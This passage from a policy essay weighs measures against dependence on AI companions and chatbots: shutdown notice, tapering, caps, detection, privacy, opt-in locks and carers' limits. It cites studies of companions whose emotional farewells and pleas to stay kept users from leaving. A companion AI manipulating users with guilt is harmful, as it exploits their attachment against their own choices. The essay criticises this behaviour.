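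When there is no urgent danger, the case for advance notice is strong. It lets people say goodbye on a day they choose, which gives back some of the control the company is taking away. But notice can mislead people if the date keeps moving. People who believe they can reverse a loss tend to keep trying, so a company should announce a final date only when it intends to keep it.

Letting users export their chats also respects their choice, though it won't help everyone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend exports in open, readable formats because a record can help people understand what the relationship meant to them. But the user who kept reviving a companion used saved conversations to do it. Adults should be free to take that risk. If a child has lost a dangerous companion, giving them a transcript to read is easier to defend than giving them a file that recreates the character on another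 service. A recreated character may disappoint users anyway, and one of the teenagers predicted that a companion rebuilt elsewhere would not feel the same.

Tapering is the least certain of these measures. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest phasing features out in stages, temporarily running old and new models side by side, and adding a "sunset mode" in which the companion acknowledges the coming change. They have not tested these designs with users, and none of the studies described here compares a gradual ending with a sudden one. Character.AI introduced time limits before its ban, but several users still described the ban as "absolute hell", and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the limits made the ban easier to bear.

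Tapering has some indirect support. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, people who were paid to use social media less for three weeks kept using it less after the payments stopped. Reducing the time spent with a companion might weaken the habit in the same way. But a person may miss what the companion says to them as well as the habit of using it, and shorter sessions could make each remaining one feel more precious. One user who left a companion by choice stopped all at once and made firm rules against a "last message" or a replacement character.

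A company that has already decided to retire a companion could test whether users do better with an abrupt end or a gradual one. It could randomly assign consenting adults either to normal access until the final date or to a daily limit that shrinks over the preceding four weeks. Two months after that date, it could compare the two groups' sleep, mood and contact with friends. It could also ask whether they had moved to another companion, since users who accepted the ending without complaint may have done so.

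Some designs build an ending into the relationship from the start. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that a companion, unlike a person, may last indefinitely, and that users may want no ending but also want to avoid the harm an endless relationship could do. In Frankfurt's terms, their first-order and second-order desires conflict. The paper suggests giving the companion a positive closing story to make parting easier. In one of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' prototypes, the companion proposes an ending once the user has made progress with other people.

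Such a proposal would help someone who had asked for a temporary companion to practise conversation with, but for anyone else it would mean the company was deciding that they were ready to leave. A planned ending should also meet the same standard as a reply to a goodbye, and not appeal to guilt or to the companion's supposed need. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was about to delete her companion when its emotional farewell made her wonder whether she should.

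## Which measures carry over to conversational AI

A betting site can count what its customers lose, and a customer who meant to risk £50 and lost £500 is clearly worse off. Games and social feeds can count only the time people spend, and an hour of play may be well spent. With a general-purpose chatbot, even time is hard to interpret, because one person may use the same chat window in a single evening to fix a spreadsheet, revise for an exam, talk about a divorce and ask for help with suicidal thoughts.

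Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68 percent had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent a product designed for companionship. Yet emotional support makes up only about 3 percent of conversations with general-purpose chatbots, according to industry reports that Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. A rule that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most use of AI for companionship, but extending it to everything chatbots do would mainly restrict other uses.

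### Why one cap doesn't fit

Suppose Priya writes software with a chatbot for eight hours a day. Karl wakes at night and asks the same chatbot whether his partner is about to leave him. He has 12 five-minute conversations a night, an hour in all, and has stopped talking to his partner about it. A daily cap of two hours would cut Priya off a quarter of the way through her workday and never affect Karl. A cap of 45 minutes would cut Karl off after his ninth conversation, but it would also take away more than nine-tenths of Priya's time with the chatbot.

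A cap on emotional conversations would spare Priya, but someone would have to decide which conversations are emotional, and the cap could cut Karl off when he most needed help.

Capping the use of romantic companions wouldn't be enough either. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions from Reddit and sorted them by the role the companion played. Signs of disruption to daily life and offline relationships appeared more often with companions acting as coaches (25 percent) or guardians (19 percent) than with romantic ones. The researchers inferred these signs from what people chose to post, so the percentages don't apply to users in general. The findings do suggest that someone can come to rely too much on a chatbot without any romantic involvement.

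### Recognising dependence

Many questionnaires on chatbot dependence adapt the symptoms of substance addiction. Milton and colleagues found that, on such scales, young adults who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent. This may be because they understood dependence mainly as using chatbots constantly, wanting efficiency and tending to delegate tasks.

The teenagers' posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied come closer to describing loss of control. One user described near-daily chatbot use and, more importantly, "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people".

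Companies can look for signs of dependence in users' conversations. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would now be about 1.35 million people. Emotional attachment is not the same as dependence, though, and many of these users may be content.

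*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy that tries to separate reliance on AI from overreliance. It treats relying on an AI for comfort as something that can be harmless, but that becomes overreliance when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. The taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified, and records harm separately under 35 headings.

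The researchers applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63 percent of the histories, but harm linked to the AI appeared in only 10.5 percent. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is what many users want from these products. Five histories contained 61 percent of the messages that showed any of the behaviours. A single sign is therefore weak evidence of harm, and the researchers recommend responding only when behaviours recur and occur together.

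They also tested whether three openly available language models could find the behaviours. At least one setup did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. Every setup missed compulsive return to the chatbot and the feeling of no longer needing to talk to other people, which are among the behaviours closest to dependence. Both were very rare in the data, with one and five examples.

Transcripts are poor evidence of compulsive return. Among the histories with usable dates, half covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show someone returning night after night. The researchers also excluded histories that consisted only of roleplay, because a character's words may not reflect the user's feelings. But *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) identifies escapist roleplay as one of its three types, so the researchers' taxonomy may miss many people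 who roleplay compulsively.

The detectors would also do worse in real use, because the target behaviour is rarer there. In the tests, one message in five contained it. In the full set of conversations, users deferred to the AI on emotional matters in only 87 of 12,726 messages. If a detector caught 90 percent of such messages and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others, 88 percent of its alerts in the test would be right. Among 10,000 ordinary messages, it would catch about 61 real cases and wrongly flag about 298 others, so only 17 percent of its alerts would be right.

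A log of when someone opens the app would show compulsive returns to it better than a transcript would, and nobody would have to read the conversation. But only the user could say whether the pattern was a problem.

### What a month of daily use does

Three randomised studies have followed people through several weeks of daily chatbot use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing the *New York Times* word games. It found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a survey. In the chatbot group, 22 percent said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 62 percent of the word-game group. Six people were still chatting with Replika, and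 26 were still playing the word games.

This is good evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook most people who try them. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because someone can do something every day for years, such as a crossword, without giving up anything they value. The participants also had not sought out a companion, and the researchers asked them to keep sensitive information out of their chats, so their average result is a poor guide to how a lonely person who confides in a chatbot every night would fare.

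What people discuss with a chatbot seems to affect whether they come to prefer AI for personal conversations. Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on randomly assigned topics. Across the whole group, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but did not rise among those assigned non-personal topics.

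Random assignment suggests that personal conversation caused the shift, but some doubt remains. At the start, 31.6 percent of the personal group and 20.2 percent of the non-personal group already favoured AI, a wider gap than random assignment usually leaves. The analysis kept only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, which may have made the groups less alike. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences. They did not measure whom people actually turned to afterwards.

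Kirk and colleagues altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and ready to claim feelings. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Over the same period, people felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Much of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

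The researchers compare this to addictions in which people go on wanting something they like less and less. The comparison is suggestive, but missing a daily conversation for a while is far from losing control. People rated the warmer versions no more helpful than the cooler ones, so a company could make its chatbot less relationship-seeking by default without making it less useful. Users would still lose something, because moderate warmth was the most appealing setting as well as the one that produced the most attachment.

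The three studies' findings are reasonably compatible because they measured different things. A person can stop using Replika when a study ends and still be more willing to confide in an AI the next time something goes wrong. The shift in preferences also makes the test of what users endorse harder to interpret. Someone who says after a month that they would rather talk to an AI may have learned something about themselves, or may be like Sunstein's Mary, who would have been content with whichever option she was given.

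### The price of being watched

Detecting dependence from conversations means analysing some of the most private things people write. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) warns that emotional disclosures may end up in training data, where language models memorise them at elevated rates and outsiders may be able to extract them. Monitoring adds another record, such as a label on Karl's account marking him as emotionally dependent. The company earns more when he stays, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it could use such signals to increase engagement.

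People may also hold back when they know a system is recording them. In interviews for *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a man with mild cognitive impairment said that after seeing a recording notice, "I don't dare to say everything." A monitoring system could discourage the people it is meant to help from mentioning the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should need stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. The same principle could apply to how it collects that evidence. A usage reminder needs only a count of how often someone opens an app, which their phone can keep without sending any text to the company. A company should get the user's agreement before it analyses messages for signs of dependence or warns another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a voluntary feature that lets adults nominate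 a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Users who opt in accept some loss of privacy.

### The measures side by side

Pauses on phones are meant to discourage use, but most research on friction in chatbots has had other aims. For example, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) presents six designs meant to make people think about an AI's answers. The researchers discarded ideas such as random capital letters and shaking text because these only got in the way. There is also little evidence on limits that chatbot users set for themselves. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* examines 79 Reddit entries about attempts to recover from chatbot addiction. The most common approach was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account, which worked for some people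 but not others.

| Measure | Who chooses | Cost of refusal | Best evidence from another domain | Evidence in chatbots | Verdict for adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | The user, a company or a regulator | A few seconds | Phone users who installed a pause opened chosen apps 57% less; no control group | Design studies, none on dependence | Acceptable if brief and easy to remove for good |
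| Usage reminder | A company or legislature | One tap | A pop-up ended about 1% of long slots sessions | No published effect on use | Acceptable, but expect little |
| Cooling-off period | The user, as part of a limit they set | About a day's wait | No trial isolates the wait | None | Apply it when users loosen their own limits |
| Opt-in limit | The user | None, since nobody has to set one | Phone limits cut use of chosen apps by 22 minutes a day, but most of that time moved to other apps and devices | Mixed accounts from people who deleted apps | Every companion service should offer one |
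| Changed default | A company or regulator, until the user changes it | A visit to the settings | TikTok's 60-minute default cut teenagers' use by 1.4% | Kirk and colleagues: cooler models produced less attachment and were as helpful | Promising for the chatbot's manner, weak for time limits |
| Removal of engagement features | A company or regulator | Loss of the feature, unless users can restore it | Facebook users with a chronological feed spent about 21% less time there | People stayed 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye and up to 98 after a manipulative one | Remove pleas to stay, unless the user asks for them; let adults restore other features |
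| Mandatory limit | A regulator or company | No refusal, except by switching service | Losses per Dutch gambling account fell 31%, but some play moved elsewhere | Meng and colleagues: some people with mild impairment resented restrictions | Unjustified for adults who can decide for themselves |
| Ban | A legislature or company | Loss of the activity | Under-16s with social media accounts in Australia fell from 52% to 42%, but use fell much less | Distress on Replika forums after a feature disappeared | Unjustified for companions in general; a dangerous product is a separate case |

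The verdicts depend on how likely a measure is to work and on what happens if it fails. A mandatory limit that doesn't help Karl still stops Priya's work, while an opt-in limit doesn't affect her because she never sets one. A company can therefore reasonably offer opt-in limits now, based on evidence from phones, but a mandatory limit would need much stronger evidence from chatbots.

### One woman's companion-free nights

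Several of these measures can work together. Nadia, an invented user, translates documents with a chatbot by day. Most nights she talks to a companion character in the same app until one in the morning, and she is fed up with being tired. On a Sunday afternoon, she sets companion-free nights from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., Sunday to Thursday, for one month.

The lock applies only to the character and its shared history. Nadia can still use the plain assistant at any hour for translation, questions and crisis help, without having to prove that she is in crisis. Because the app locks a character rather than a topic, nobody has to read her messages to enforce the rule. She could still confide in the plain assistant at midnight, but this gap is worth accepting because closing it would mean monitoring what she says and might turn her away when she needed help.

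At 10 p.m., the character says goodnight to the user once. It doesn't ask her to stay or hint at what it will tell her tomorrow, and the app sends her no messages from the character overnight.

A stricter lock takes effect as soon as Nadia asks for it, but she has to wait 24 hours for a looser one, as with many gambling limits. If she asks at 11 p.m. on Tuesday, the wait ends at 11 p.m. on Wednesday, when she tends to give in. The app should therefore ask her to confirm the change in the daytime, so that Thursday morning is the earliest it could take effect. She would lose at most two nights with the companion after changing her mind.

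The design does well on the four questions, but not perfectly. Nadia chose the restriction herself, on a calm afternoon. She can undo it with minor inconvenience, and she can delete the whole account at any time. The lock screen shows that she set the lock and when it ends, so its purpose is not hidden. The hardest question is whether the lock still serves a goal she endorses, because a month of talking, or of not talking, may change what she wants. Both her earlier and later preferences are subject to that influence. The best the app can do is let the lock expire after a month and ask her, at midday, whether she wants another.

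Switching is a more serious test. Suppose Nadia used to spend 90 minutes with the companion on each of the five nights, or 450 minutes a week. If she opens a rival app for 90 minutes on two of those nights, her time with companions falls by only 270 minutes, although the first company's records show the full 450. The company would overstate the benefit by two-thirds. In general:

**true reduction = reduction in the locked app − time moved to other companions**

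A user can switch to another chatbot in seconds, and the new one may generate pleas to stay. But chatbot users may switch less than gamblers do, because one slot machine is much like another, while a companion that has stored two years of conversations is hard to replace. No study has measured whether they do.

A lock on the phone could cover every companion app that Nadia lists, and would work even without the companies' cooperation. A national register like Gamstop would cover more, but it would also create a list of people who feel unable to control their relationship with a chatbot. Creating such a list is not justified when a phone setting can partly solve the problem.

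Nadia will also need something else to do at ten. Of the Reddit entries about recovery, only 12 mentioned activities that replicate the pull of a chatbot and eight mentioned hobbies, but these seemed to succeed more often than simply trying to stop. When she sets the lock, the app could let her choose what it will show while locked, such as her sister's number or the novel she is halfway through.

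### When capacity varies

Unlike Nadia, some adults can't understand such a lock or change their minds about it, or can do so only on good days or about some matters. Their carers often want stricter limits than they do. Meng and colleagues studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI for health questions, memory training or company. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on relatives and doctors for the other 14, who included everyone with severe impairment.

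People with mild impairment objected most to the restrictions. One man could not change the time of a reminder because the app required a face scan from a second person. Another, whose app kept telling him to consult his family, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." One doctor welcomed chatbots that push users away, fearing that AI would weaken users' already fragile relationships. A 72-year-old woman said that talking to a chatbot felt like having someone with her, and that she sometimes did not want to stop. The doctor's fear may be justified, but it is not evidence that the woman's relationships had suffered.

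Carers reported few complaints from people with severe impairment, but Meng and colleagues warn against concluding from this that strict limits suit them. A person may stop complaining because they can no longer recognise or describe a restriction, have got used to it, or have a carer who now deals with the app for them. A carer's remark that a woman "just does whatever she's told" is no evidence of what she wants, whereas one man with moderate impairment gave good evidence of his own wishes when he said that limited information was now "just right" for him, though it would once have made him angry.

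Capacity also depends on which decision is being made. Suppose Elsie, who has mild dementia, talks to an AI companion until midnight, and her son wants to cap the conversations at 30 minutes. If she can explain that the companion is software and that late nights leave her tired, and she still prefers to talk, her son has no more right to impose the cap than Nadia's brother would have. If she wants to stop at ten but loses track of time, a reminder or a lock she has agreed to would help her stop. If she believes the companion is a nephew who needs money, her son should block payments immediately, but her belief doesn't give him a reason to limit the conversations.

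While Elsie can still decide, she could record who may tighten the settings later, and how far. This resembles Ulysses ordering his crew to keep him tied to the mast, except that she may never be able to reconsider. Her instructions should therefore protect what she wants to keep as well as limit what she fears. She might write that her son can block payments but must leave her an hour with the companion each evening, even if he finds it silly.

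Any limit a carer imposes should expire after a few months unless someone else has reviewed it. If Elsie can no longer say what she thinks, the reviewer should look at how she sleeps, whether she becomes distressed when the companion stops, and what she does with the extra time. A cap may be worth keeping if it leads her son to visit more often, but not if she just sits alone without the companion.
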